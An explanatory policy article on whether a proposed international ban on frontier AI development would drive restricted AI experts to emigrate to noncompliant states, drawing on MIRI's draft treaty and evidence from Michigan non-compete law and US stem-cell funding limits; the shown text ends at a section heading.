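# Brain drain of restricted AI experts to states outside a development ban

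## What a ban would restrict and who could leave

Brain drain is the emigration of skilled people to countries that offer them better work or pay. In AI governance, it is an objection to a development ban, an agreement among states that prohibits both training AI systems above set limits and doing research that would advance them. Such a ban would make the work of some thousands of specialists illegal. Any capable government that stayed outside could then offer them the jobs they had lost, and the coalition (the states that have accepted the ban and enforce it) would in effect have supplied staff to the projects it wanted to stop. A noncompliant state is one that could employ these specialists because it never joined the ban or because it joined and breaks it. A restricted expert is a person whose knowledge of AI development brings them under the ban's limits on work, movement or assistance.

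Employers already compete hard for these people. Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, spent $3.152 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, put the monthly cost per employee above $100,000. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reported that OpenAI's British arm had an average of 110 staff that year and spent about £2.3 million on each, mostly in salaries and share awards. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) gives pay packages of hundreds of millions of dollars and more for the very few who can design and train the most capable models. Much of this pay comes as shares, whose value would probably fall if the company could no longer build its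 next model. Experts could therefore lose wealth as well as work under a ban, though those who had already sold a large award could afford to stay in their home country and do something else.

How much a holdout state could offer foreign experts depends on which states hold out. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the NATO members and China sign, and that the states left outside have "much less but non-negligible capability" to develop advanced AI. Finke regards even this as a pessimistic case, since the signatories would press the others to join. If China or the United States refused, experts who moved there would find large AI companies already operating.

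### The draft agreement

No state has adopted a development ban, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, has made a detailed proposal for one. MIRI's staff argue that artificial superintelligence, AI far better than people at every mental task, would probably kill everyone if developers built it with present methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty of fifteen articles, with the United States and China as its first leaders. They acknowledged that the political will for it was missing, and did so again when the paper appeared in conference proceedings the following July (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026).

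The draft measures the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 would be unrestricted. A separate limit of 10^23 would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement. These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. Much of what AI companies did in 2025 would therefore be illegal to repeat.

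To make the limits enforceable, the draft would move every sizeable group of AI chips into monitored buildings. The cut-off is 16 H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the computing speed of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, they would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24. A person with a small private cluster could therefore experiment, but could not quickly reach the prohibited level.

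Limits on chips and training would leave one route open. Developers keep finding methods that reach the same result with less computing, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the training needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, what takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and the inspectors would have to look for clusters a hundredth of the size. Article VIII is the answer to this, and it is the part of the draft that falls most directly on people. It restricts four kinds of research:

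- better methods for training general-purpose AI, where they would greatly raise its abilities or cut the computing it needs;
- methods for spreading training over many sites, or for slipping under the computing thresholds;
- advances in making AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A technical body serving the coalition would classify all such work as controlled or prohibited. Controlled research could continue under monitoring, but each state would have to prevent prohibited research on its own territory. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

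Under Article IX, each state would have a domestic agency keep in touch with researchers whose work is near the boundary of restricted research, tell them where that boundary is, and impose penalties strong enough to deter violations. Scher and colleagues think these penalties may need to be severe, and cite the fines and prison terms in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The coalition could also have American and Chinese officials interview people who had worked on restricted topics, track their employment, and place auditors inside organisations such as former AI companies. Interviews and employment monitoring could extend to researchers in adjacent fields who had never done restricted work.

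A ban would affect some experts much more than others. People who invent training methods for general models could no longer work in their field. Engineers who keep existing models running for customers could carry on, because the draft allows continued use of current AI, and demand for specialists who test models for safety might grow. Restricted experts would not necessarily be unemployed, and an estimate of emigration that starts from every AI worker in the coalition will be too high.

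### How many people

Scher and colleagues give five head counts from 2025, ranging from a group that would fit in a lecture hall to one as large as a country's population.

| Group | Estimate | How they reached it |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to developing the most advanced models | Probably hundreds | Common opinion in the field, and an interview with David Luan, head of Amazon's AGI research lab |
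| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists for six models, with an allowance for companies that publish none |
| People attending top AI conferences | About 70,000 | An attendance estimate |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Total staff of ten companies, 896,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | Users of a model-sharing site and students of a popular online course |

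The second figure, 5,000, is the most useful for thinking about a ban, but it is rough. The six lists name 470 people for OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Meta's Llama 3, and 544 for three Chinese models together, a total of 2,708. The rest of the estimate, nearly half, is a judgement covering Anthropic, xAI and other companies with no usable list. The lists are also uneven because companies differ in whom they credit, and a person who changed employer between two models may appear twice.

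Luan said that fewer than 150 people could be trusted to build a frontier model with a very large computing budget. This is one executive's opinion about who could lead such a project. Many more people could do useful work on one, and even more could copy a model that others had already described in print.

Staff numbers have grown since. According to EconoTimes' account of Anthropic's registration filing, the company had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. The 5,300 includes sales, legal and office staff, so it cannot replace the 2025 estimate, but 5,000 for all the top companies together now seems too low.

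Automation complicates the count further. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers now have an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It says people still set the priorities and judge the results. If the trend continues, a noncompliant project that can get such systems may need fewer junior researchers than the head counts imply, and the loss of one person with good judgement may matter more.

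Lists from top companies would also miss some researchers. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) estimates the number of machine-learning researchers at firms that together employ 3 million consultants. Some of the estimates are small and very uncertain, such as about 6 among the 21,000 staff of Publicis Sapient, with a range of 2 to 19, and about 5 among the 510 staff of Presight in the United Arab Emirates, with a range of 2 to 11. *AI Sovereignty* notes that many programmers skip formal degrees and go straight to work, so conference attendance and publication counts are also poor substitutes for a census.

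A coalition enforcing the ban could plausibly know the names and employers of 5,000 people, and Scher and colleagues think it could track a significant fraction of the top researchers. Tracking 70,000 people would be a much larger undertaking and would intrude far more on people who pose no risk.

### Three kinds of restriction

Discussion of a ban often runs together three rules that act on experts in different ways.

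A restriction on work makes certain research or training illegal inside the coalition. It gives some experts a reason to leave but does nothing to stop them. Articles IV and VIII of the draft restrict work in this way.

A state can restrict experts from leaving by refusing them passports, requiring permits to travel or making departure a crime. None of the draft's fifteen articles imposes such a restriction. Where the draft addresses movement, it aims to protect it. Article X would offer whistleblowers asylum and safe travel documents, and bar states from restricting their movement in retaliation. MIRI comes closest to an exit rule in a separate post about states outside the agreement, which advises governments to discourage researchers with sensitive knowledge from visiting those states.

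A restriction on assistance forbids helping prohibited projects wherever they are. Article VIII includes such a do-not-assist duty, which covers funding, teaching, supervising and publishing, among other things. As worded, the duty binds states, so a government would still have to pass a law before it could prosecute a citizen for work done abroad.

The last of these rules matters because an expert can help a foreign project without moving. Scher and colleagues describe a company in one country that hires an employee in a second, who operates chips in a third. A ban on assistance would cover that employee, which an exit ban would not, but someone would have to notice the work before the ban could be enforced. If a coalition member runs a secret project, its experts can work on it without a visa or a foreign employer.

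### What has to happen before an expert is lost

Displacement is the movement of experts to a noncompliant state because of the restriction, not counting those who would have moved anyway. An expert adds to a foreign programme in this way only if they want to go, they can go, a noncompliant state admits them and pays them enough, and they have the means to work once there.

An expert ends up working abroad only if every link in the chain holds, which makes large outflows harder than the pay figures alone suggest. As an illustration, if half of the people who reach each of the four links get past it, about 310 of 5,000 experts would end up working abroad. That is a small share of the profession, but more than twice the number of people Luan would trust with a frontier project, so knowing who leaves is more informative than knowing the total. The links are also not independent in practice,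 because a foreign government will make its best offers to the people it most needs, and a good offer can make someone want to leave.

Experts might leave because the ban cost them their work and income, but they might stay because of family, language and a settled life, or because they agree with the ban. Scher and colleagues expect most researchers to prefer a lawful job to an unlawful one. That is a reasonable guess about the majority, but it is weak evidence about the few hundred who matter most. Better evidence comes from professions in which governments have restricted the work and researchers have then tracked who moved.

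Whether an expert can leave depends mainly on the law and its enforcement. Under the draft as written, most people could leave without being stopped, but they would risk prosecution afterwards.

The third link depends on the host state. A government that wants foreign experts has to issue visas, offer salaries somewhat comparable to those in San Francisco or London, and persuade people to live in its country. Several states have run talent programmes for years, and researchers can measure the results.

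The draft relies mostly on limiting the host state's access to computing hardware. Article VI sets a presumption against selling AI chips, or the machines that make them, to any state outside the agreement. This would matter less for states that already hold a stock of chips. An expert who moves to a state with only a few dozen advanced chips can do little with their knowledge there, unless the state smuggles in more or wants the expert for research that needs less computing. German weapons specialists faced a similar problem after 1945, when the states that took them in differed greatly in the factories, materials and colleagues they could provide.

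## Four views on whether experts would leave and what to do

Writers on AI policy disagree about how much it would matter that restricted experts could move abroad. Some think a development ban would send experts to the least careful states, and count this as a reason against one. Others expect that few would leave and that those few would achieve little. Among people who want a ban but worry about emigration, some would rely on laws that still apply to experts abroad, and others would rather pay experts to stay. Most of these writers discuss emigration in only a few sentences of a longer argument about something else, so making the best case for a view often requires combining what several of them wrote.

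### Controls would hand experts to other states

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wants a ban, wrote in a post on states outside the agreement that only a small number of researchers can advance the most capable AI. If "even a few of them relocate" to such states, projects there would benefit out of proportion to the number who moved. The coalition would lose talent, and the projects it wanted to stop would gain dangerous knowledge. A government that foresaw this might refuse to join, since it would be giving up its lead and helping a less careful state overtake it.

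MIRI adds that talent flight would worsen the other problems holdouts cause. A coalition member that wanted to cheat could place its research in a noncompliant state, and could do so more easily if skilled staff already lived there. Researchers in that state could also look for ways to train models with fewer chips, which would weaken the coalition's control over hardware. MIRI thinks a state with little hardware would need many years to cancel the coalition's advantage this way. Experts who arrived already knowing the best methods might shorten that time.

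A broader objection is that development would continue abroad even if no experts emigrated. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argued that safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations" and that other states would use any limits on American companies to catch up or race ahead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, they estimate that the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. They use these figures to argue for a ban that covers every state, while McBride and Thierer cite the same concern to argue against any binding limit.

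AI companies have made a version of this argument about themselves. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) collected what they told the US government when it asked for advice on its AI plan. Anthropic warned that American developers might have to relocate overseas if the country could not meet their need for electricity, and added that authoritarian governments were already courting them. Abiri calls the reasoning behind this and many similar statements the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a state should keep rules to a minimum until it has won the AI race. Abiri rejects this belief, arguing that AI spreads so quickly that a race without rules gives rivals the same dangerous abilities.

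A rival state could do all of this catching up with its own researchers, so the broader objection could be right even if no experts emigrated. Evidence about emigration therefore cannot settle that objection, but it is relevant to the narrower claim that the ban itself would make the rival stronger.

The objection is also stronger against a ban by one state than against a ban by a large coalition. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, which Leahy and Alfour wrote for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, considers a ban on new data centres in the United States only. They expect companies would respond by putting their money and staff into better algorithms, or by building in countries such as the United Arab Emirates or China. They also complain that employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have already taken their knowledge to Chinese companies. They conclude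 that states should prohibit superintelligence everywhere, through agreements that take effect only once enough states have joined. Under such agreements, no state would release its experts until most of the possible employers had accepted the ban.

Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, was more concerned with which experts would leave than with how many. Belrose, an AI researcher, predicted a "brain drain of the least safety-conscious AI researchers" to laboratories in countries that had not paused. Belrose assumed that a realistic pause would leave out some major states, and that their governments would spend more on AI in the hope of leaping ahead. Belrose added that some of their recruits could work remotely from their Western homes.

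Under a ban, every restricted expert would lose work that they like and are good at. Those who think advanced AI is dangerous would at least believe that the ban protected them and their families, while those who think the danger is imaginary would see no benefit. If this difference affects the decision to move at all, the people who leave will be less worried on average than the people who stay. This is a selection effect, in which those who leave (or, in other cases, those who receive a grant) differ from the rest in ways that change the result.

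Even a small outflow could consist mostly of experts who dismiss the danger. Suppose that 500 of 5,000 experts think the danger is negligible, and that one in ten of them leaves, compared with one in a hundred of the others. Then 95 people leave, and 50 of them are unworried, so people who dismiss the danger make up a tenth of the profession but more than half of the emigrants. These numbers are invented, but they show why the selection argument does not need a mass exodus. A laboratory staffed by these emigrants would have fewer people inclined to object to a risky experiment, and Belrose expects it would also work under looser rules.

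Belrose's opponents Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept part of this. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues for a worldwide ban, but they concede in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the book's website, that research bans would not stop everyone. They write that some prominent scientists and executives have already said that destroying humanity would be acceptable for the sake of progress. People who believe this would presumably be among the last to stop the work.

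Unworried researchers moving abroad would not necessarily make the world more dangerous than it is without a ban, because the same researchers already work today, many of them at the best-equipped companies in the world. The selection argument counts against a ban only if cautious colleagues or company rules now restrain these researchers, moving would free them from that restraint, and the host could give them enough to work with. Belrose's essay includes little about what a host could provide.

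### Few would go, and they would achieve little

No single author makes the full case for the opposite view, that emigration would do little harm. Writers on criminal law, the relocation of companies and the history of innovation each give one reason to expect this.

In *Why a research ban?*, also on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that making it illegal to publish clever new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations. Police and intelligence agencies could deal with the rest. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses more cautiously that total effort on such research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, because people would fear prison and disgrace and investors would withdraw their money. Scher calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the restrictions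 will be enforced.

These guesses are further apart than they look. A tenth of a percent of 5,000 experts is 5 people, while 1 to 10 percent of their combined effort equals the full-time work of 50 to 500 people. Both guesses also describe people who live under the coalition's laws. A noncompliant state would offer them a place where the work was legal, so neither figure can be used to estimate how many would accept.

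Reputation might keep experts from leaving even where the law could not. Yudkowsky and Soares expect holdouts to lose their funding and the company of their peers, and to make slower progress as a result. They point to the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists voluntarily gave up certain recombinant DNA experiments they thought too risky. AI researchers have made no such agreement, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the field would first have to take the danger seriously. Family is another reason to stay, though none of these writers develops it. An expert with a partner's career and children's schooling to consider would need a very good offer to move to a country that most of the world treated as an outlaw.

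On one view, experts who did leave would lose much of what makes them productive, because a few emigrants cannot take their suppliers, investors and experienced colleagues with them. According to *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and such clusters are hard to build and maintain. When regulation crushes one, it typically does not reappear in another country.

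Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* applies similar reasoning to whole companies. To escape American control, a company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property. Without asking Congress, the president could block the chips under export law and freeze the transactions under emergency economic powers. The company couldn't realistically move its chips in secret, because smugglers often move them in batches of a few thousand and a leading company would need millions. According to the essay, individuals could still leave with their private money, but what they had memorised probably wouldn't be enough to compete with the companies that remained.

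That last judgement only partly applies to a ban. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was imagining a single company that flees while its American rivals keep improving their models. Under a ban, those rivals would have stopped, so the emigrants would not have to keep pace with anyone. They could surpass the best pre-ban models slowly, over several years, if nobody interrupted them.

The experts would also need somewhere to go. A reader commenting on *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* on the web forum LessWrong argues that hardly any country is both rich enough to host a frontier AI company and independent of the great powers, and that smaller countries already lie in the sphere of the United States, China or the European Union. Yudkowsky and Soares add in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* that a government that understood the danger would not want the work on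 its territory. A leader who did not understand it would still hesitate if the major powers had said plainly that they would treat the attempt as a threat to their lives. The coalition would also control the supply of advanced chips.

These barriers add up, but several depend on both the United States and China belonging to the coalition. If China stayed out, it could also protect emigrants from foreign pressure, and most of the barriers would disappear at once.

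### The law must follow the person

A research ban that ended at the border would punish an engineer who stayed and disobeyed, but not one who moved abroad and did the same work. People who think the risk of emigration is real, but still want a ban, can try to close this gap by making the ban apply to experts wherever they work.

The do-not-assist duty in Scher and colleagues' draft binds states, but MIRI, in its post on holdout states, treats the duty as applying to people and organisations wherever they are. MIRI wants experts to know that they risk arrest even if they have moved to a state outside the agreement. It would also use interviews and auditors to uncover plans for secret relocation. A footnote in the draft goes further and suggests that governments might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

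Such a duty would be easiest to enforce against the remote worker Belrose describes, whose house, bank account and passport are within reach of the coalition's police. It would be harder to enforce against an expert who had emigrated, since the host state could refuse to hand them over. The strength of the threat would then depend on how much the expert would lose by never being able to visit a coalition state again. That could be a serious loss for someone with parents or business interests there, but it would matter little to someone who had always meant to return to the country now recruiting them.

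Limits on travel would act earlier. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher responded to the complaint that a ban would deny AI researchers freedom of movement. Scher said the US government already tries very hard to stop soldiers and intelligence staff from defecting to its enemies, and could apply the same methods to AI. The comparison is good in that the secret in both cases is in a person's head, but it is weakened by the fact that intelligence officers accept special obligations before they learn anything secret. AI researchers took private jobs without any such condition, and some are citizens of the states they might move to.

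Scher's 2026 paper lists 28 ways to check that research has stopped, several of which bear directly on recruitment. Financial intelligence could pick up signs of hiring. Investigators could make false job offers to catch researchers willing to join a secret project. Experts who knew about these stings would have to wonder whether a genuine offer from abroad came from the police, and that doubt might deter more people than the arrests. Scher warns that governments could misuse such methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

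China already restricts the movement of AI experts, though its aim is to keep them developing AI at home. Under rules in force since 15 September 2026, the authorities can bar people from leaving if they suspect them of breaking export or technology-trade rules in ways that may threaten industrial or technological security, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). Limits of this kind are therefore possible, at least in a state with few legal checks on its police.

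The selection argument and the case for legal control are both strongest for researchers who think the danger is nonsense. They will not stay because they believe in the ban, and they may care more about the work than about pay, so the coalition may have little way to keep them except penalties and a closed border.

### Experts should be paid to stay

Force gives experts a reason to leave, which its supporters tend to overlook. The alternative is a redirection programme, which pays weapons experts or other restricted experts to do permitted work.

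Several supporters of a ban have proposed paying AI experts to do safer work, without giving much detail. MIRI proposes that the coalition fund jobs in safer research for former AI developers, partly to make them more expensive for noncompliant states to hire. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, in a footnote, paying the researchers who drive algorithmic progress to work outside AI or on AI research that carries negligible risk. They think this could work while there are only hundreds or thousands of these researchers, and cite the American effort to find civilian work for Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. Scher and colleagues cite the same effort, and also Operation Paperclip, which brought German rocket engineers into American employment after 1945, as a precedent for controlling researchers "by simply paying them well".

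Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call human expertise a "critical node" in AI development. They list how to steer the key people towards safer work as a question for future research, which suggests the idea is still at an early stage.

Another view is that coercion makes matters worse. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that China had extended its travel limits to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, who now need permission for even a short trip abroad. According to a summary by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), Bloomberg concluded that the policy might force specialists with global ambitions to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. A rule meant to keep senior people might therefore drive out the juniors who would have replaced them. Experts who expected the border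 to close would have the same incentive to leave in the months before a development ban took effect, especially those with the best foreign offers.

Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told a commission of the US Congress that China's drive to recruit AI researchers had benefited from American policies that repelled foreign talent. Lohn made this remark in passing, about policies unrelated to a ban, but it fits the idea that a government can push experts towards a rival by making them feel unwelcome. Lohn also describes China as using both carrots and sticks to bring researchers in. Experts may therefore also face pressure from the recruiting state, which a salary at home would not remove.

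Payment also has practical advantages. It requires no arrest or extradition, and an expert with a funded post has an employer and colleagues who would notice a disappearance. Payment might also persuade people who lost valuable shares because of the ban that the coalition had treated them fairly, which could make them less likely to accept a foreign recruiter's offer.

Paying experts not to leave has two serious problems. A programme open to everyone will mostly pay people who would never have left, and its organisers will be tempted to count each of them as a success. Money may also fail to keep the experts who matter most. Scher's paper lists ideologically motivated researchers among the likely violators of a ban, and someone who believes building superintelligence is the most important thing anyone can do will not be satisfied by a grant to study crop diseases.

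Safety research is the obvious work for former developers, but Belrose argues that it is "almost inseparable" from research to make models more capable. If that is right, a coalition that paid its best experts to make AI safer might also fund some of the progress it had banned. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to have recognized this, since they limit their suggestion to research with negligible risk. That limit would rule out some of the work experts would most like to do.

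### How the views combine

MIRI's staff hold parts of all four views without contradiction. They warn that a few relocations could do great harm, expect law and stigma to deter nearly everyone, want penalties that reach abroad, and would fund new careers. Someone can expect only twenty experts to leave under a well-made ban and still think those twenty are worth a large effort to keep. The low forecast also depends on that effort, because Scher's estimate of the fall in research assumes credible enforcement, so it is not evidence that enforcement is unnecessary.

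MIRI warns in its post that a few arriving experts would give a foreign project disproportionate capability, but it also writes that many of the problems with holdout states are "moot if they simply don't have the chips". These claims are in tension, though both can be true if the warning applies mainly to states that already have chips or want research that needs few of them.

Penalties and payment are also easier to combine than their supporters' arguments imply. Scher and colleagues describe incentives as a complement to penalties. A coalition could forbid its experts to assist prohibited projects, pay them well to do something else, and leave them free to travel. Barring them from leaving would be harder to combine with a policy of goodwill, because the experts it was trying to reassure would learn that it did not trust them. Much of the disagreement is therefore about exit controls,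 and less about whether experts should have any legal duty at all.

Belrose and MIRI both accept the risk that experts would leave, but differ most over what to conclude from it. Belrose opposes a pause partly because the least cautious researchers would probably leave, and would oppose even a global pause because of the power governments would need to enforce it. Evidence that countries could easily keep their experts at home would therefore remove only one of Belrose's objections.

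### The questions that divide them

These arguments depend mostly on five questions of fact, or cruxes. A different answer to any of them should change a person's view.

- Do restrictions make experts move? Belrose's prediction needs a substantial effect, at least among those who dismiss the danger.
- Can outside states attract them? If generous recruitment schemes have mostly failed to move leading scientists, a ban could cause a good deal of resentment and little emigration.
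- How much would a host gain? The answer depends on whether a small group can pass on what it knows without its old colleagues and equipment. It may also change with time. Scher expects that once AI systems can do AI research well enough, a secret project will need only computing power, and the departure of a human expert will then matter much less than it does now.
- Does law hold them? Most people obey the law where they live. The doubtful cases are experts who have moved to a place where the work is legal, and those who would leave early because they expected exit controls.
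- Does money hold them? A grant may keep an expert at home, or may go to someone who had no intention of leaving. To tell these apart, one has to know what similar experts did without the money, and whether the people most useful to a foreign programme were among those who took it.

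## Do restrictions on work make experts move?

To measure how many experts leave because of a restriction, researchers have to estimate how many would have left anyway, usually by looking at similar people it did not affect. They have done this fairly well for engineers in Michigan, but less well for stem-cell biologists and for scientists of Chinese descent in the United States.

### Non-compete agreements in Michigan

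A non-compete agreement is a promise, usually part of an employment contract, not to join a competitor for a year or two after leaving a job. Michigan banned such agreements in 1905, but its legislature accidentally repealed the ban in 1985 while reforming the state's antitrust law. Courts could then enforce agreements that had been signed under the ban. Many firms probably had some on file, because employers often write them even in states that do not recognise them.

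*Regional disadvantage* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) used this mistake as a natural experiment, an unplanned change that affects one group and leaves a similar group alone. An engineer could escape a non-compete by moving to a state such as California, whose judges may refuse to enforce even agreements signed elsewhere. An AI expert who moved to a noncompliant state would escape a development ban in much the same way.

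To see how many people did this, Marx and colleagues used American patents from 1975 to 2005 to reconstruct the careers of 540,780 inventors. Each patent lists the inventor's name, home town and employer. If two successive patents by the same person show different employers in different states, the person has probably moved. The main comparison uses 23,351 patents from 1975 to 1996, all by people who were already inventing before the reform. A third of these patents came from Michigan, and the rest came from similar inventors in ten states where non-competes stayed unenforceable throughout, including California and Minnesota.

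The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in Michigan with the change in the other ten states over the same years. A national recession would have affected moves in both groups, so the comparison should remove its influence and leave the effect of the law. This works only if moves in both groups would have followed the same trend had Michigan kept its ban, which nobody can check directly.

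The table gives the share of patents that revealed a move to a new employer in a state that did not enforce non-competes.

| Where the inventor lived | Before the reform | After the reform | Relative risk (after divided by before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.24% | 0.32% | 1.35 |
| Ten comparison states | 0.20% | 0.13% | 0.68 |

The law appears to have doubled this kind of emigration, since 1.35 is twice 0.68. But Michigan's rate rose by only a third, and the doubling depends at least as much on the fall in the comparison states as on that rise.

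The absolute numbers are small. If Michigan's rate had fallen as it did in the other states, it would have been about 0.16 percent instead of 0.32. Suppose that 5,000 inventors each file five more patents. At the lower rate, about 40 of them would move to a state that does not enforce non-competes, and at the higher rate about 80 would. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because patents do not record the move of anyone who then stopped inventing.

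The size of the effect is also uncertain. After adjusting for differences between inventors, Marx and colleagues estimated that the risk of moving rose about sevenfold in Michigan and by 58 percent elsewhere, a much larger gap than in the raw figures. The estimated rate in Michigan after the reform was still only 0.31 percent.

It is more certain that the law had some effect. Marx and colleagues repeated the analysis as if Ohio had changed its law, then for every other state with at least 1 percent of the country's patents. None showed a similar rise. Michigan firms did not start transferring more of their own staff to other states, which fits the explanation because a non-compete does not affect people who stay with their employer. The result also held when the researchers excluded moves to California, so the appeal of Silicon Valley cannot explain it.

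Moves from Michigan to states that did enforce non-competes became less common, so some of the extra emigrants may have been people who would have left Michigan anyway but chose a different destination. A development ban could similarly redirect researchers who were already planning to work abroad. They would add to a noncompliant state's workforce even if the total number of emigrants stayed the same.

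Marx and colleagues conclude that Michigan's law drove out the best inventors in particular, which would be bad for a coalition, but most of the gap they found comes from changes in the comparison states. Among inventors whose earlier patents had an above-median number of citations, the relative risk of leaving was 187 percent higher in Michigan than in the comparison states. Among the rest it was 46 percent higher. Yet the rate of leaving for highly cited inventors in Michigan hardly changed, going from 0.27 to 0.31 percent, while the rate for less cited inventors rose from 0.20 to 0.33 percent. In the comparison states, the rate for highly cited inventors fell from 0.26 to 0.10 percent for reasons unrelated to Michigan's law. Without California and Connecticut, which produced most of that fall, the 187 and 46 percent figures drop to 76 and 25 percent.

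The evidence is stronger for inventors who had worked with many others. Their emigration rate from Michigan more than doubled, from 0.21 to 0.51 percent, while the rate for less connected inventors fell slightly. People with many former collaborators hear about more jobs, and employers elsewhere are more likely to know their work. Belrose expects a ban to select for researchers who dismiss the danger of AI. The Michigan figures suggest it would also select for researchers with good contacts abroad, whatever they think of the danger.

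### Limits on stem-cell funding

In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Researchers at the time had to destroy an embryo to obtain them. Under the new policy, federal grants could pay for work on cell lines that already existed but not for creating or studying new ones. Scientists could still do both with private or state money.

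Many people predicted an exodus. Roger Pedersen, a well-known stem-cell scientist, left the University of California at San Francisco for Britain that summer. He had decided to go before Bush announced the policy, and he gave political uncertainty as a main reason.

Aaron Levine, then a doctoral student at Princeton, surveyed American stem-cell scientists in 2005 and scientists in less controversial biomedical fields a few months later. California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) quotes the results. Heads of stem-cell laboratories were 1.6 times as likely as other laboratory heads to have had a job offer in the previous year, and 5.3 times as likely to have had one from abroad. About 12 percent had offers from both home and abroad.

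These ratios are large, but they measure what employers wanted. Stem-cell research was fashionable, so its leading scientists would have attracted offers under any funding policy. The groups also differed in background. *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (Levine, 2006) reports that 35 percent of the stem-cell laboratory heads were born outside the United States, compared with 20 percent of the others. People who grew up abroad may receive more foreign offers whatever they study.

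Levine also asked about plans to move. About 34 percent of stem-cell laboratory heads thought they were likely to leave their institution within three or four years to continue their research elsewhere, compared with 21 percent in other fields. Most of these moves would have been within the country. The response rates were 35 and 27 percent, and scientists who were angry about the policy may have been more likely to respond.

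The most relevant evidence for a development ban comes from American states that went further than Bush and banned the research itself. Louisiana and South Dakota, for example, prevented scientists from creating new embryonic cell lines. Levine compared stem-cell scientists in restrictive states with other biomedical scientists in the same states, which should account for drawbacks that both groups face, such as low salaries. Restrictive laws raised stem-cell scientists' stated likelihood of leaving by about 1.1 points on a scale from one to ten. That increase is noticeable but not large, and people often don't carry out such plans.

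When Levine asked laboratory heads what would matter most in choosing a new place to work, 37 percent picked the strength of the collaborator network and only 15 percent picked state funding for stem-cell research. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists*, which looked closely at China and Singapore, found that permissive laws made a country more attractive. But China appealed mainly to American scientists of Chinese origin. A noncompliant state that offered legal permission and little else might therefore attract few people beyond its own diaspora.

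Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect of Bush's policy on research instead of on people. They counted how many papers cited 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells each year, separating American authors from foreign ones, and did the same for papers on RNA interference, a technique for silencing genes. Both fields began growing quickly in 1998 after breakthroughs in the United States, but the policy affected only stem cells. They could therefore use RNA interference to estimate how the American share of stem-cell research would have developed without the policy.

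By this measure, American research on embryonic stem cells was 35 to 40 percent below the expected level after 2001. The shortfall was largest in 2002 and 2003, at almost 59 percent, and averaged 29 percent from 2004 to 2007. By 2007, Furman and colleagues no longer found a statistically clear difference between actual and expected American output.

Scientists found ways around the rule without emigrating. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign co-authors fell in 2001 but was unaffected in later years, while the number written by Americans alone fell much more. American scientists could get access to foreign money and cell lines by working with laboratories in more permissive countries. Rich universities also raised private funds. Harvard's stem-cell institute had collected about $50 million from donors by 2006 and kept its embryonic research physically separate from anything that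 federal grants paid for. Output at the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while output at other institutions recovered only partly.

The figures do not measure how many scientists left. American output could have fallen because people emigrated, changed topic, or published less. Enough scientists seem to have changed topic to complicate the analysis. Furman and colleagues decided against using research on animal and adult stem cells as their main comparison because scientists could easily switch to it. When they used it as a secondary comparison, American embryonic stem cell research was clearly behind only in 2002 and 2003. They also could not separate the effect of Bush's policy from the effect of the uncertainty before it. The shortfall was already about 51 percent in 2001, although the policy came in August of that year and papers take months to appear.

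### Qian Xuesen

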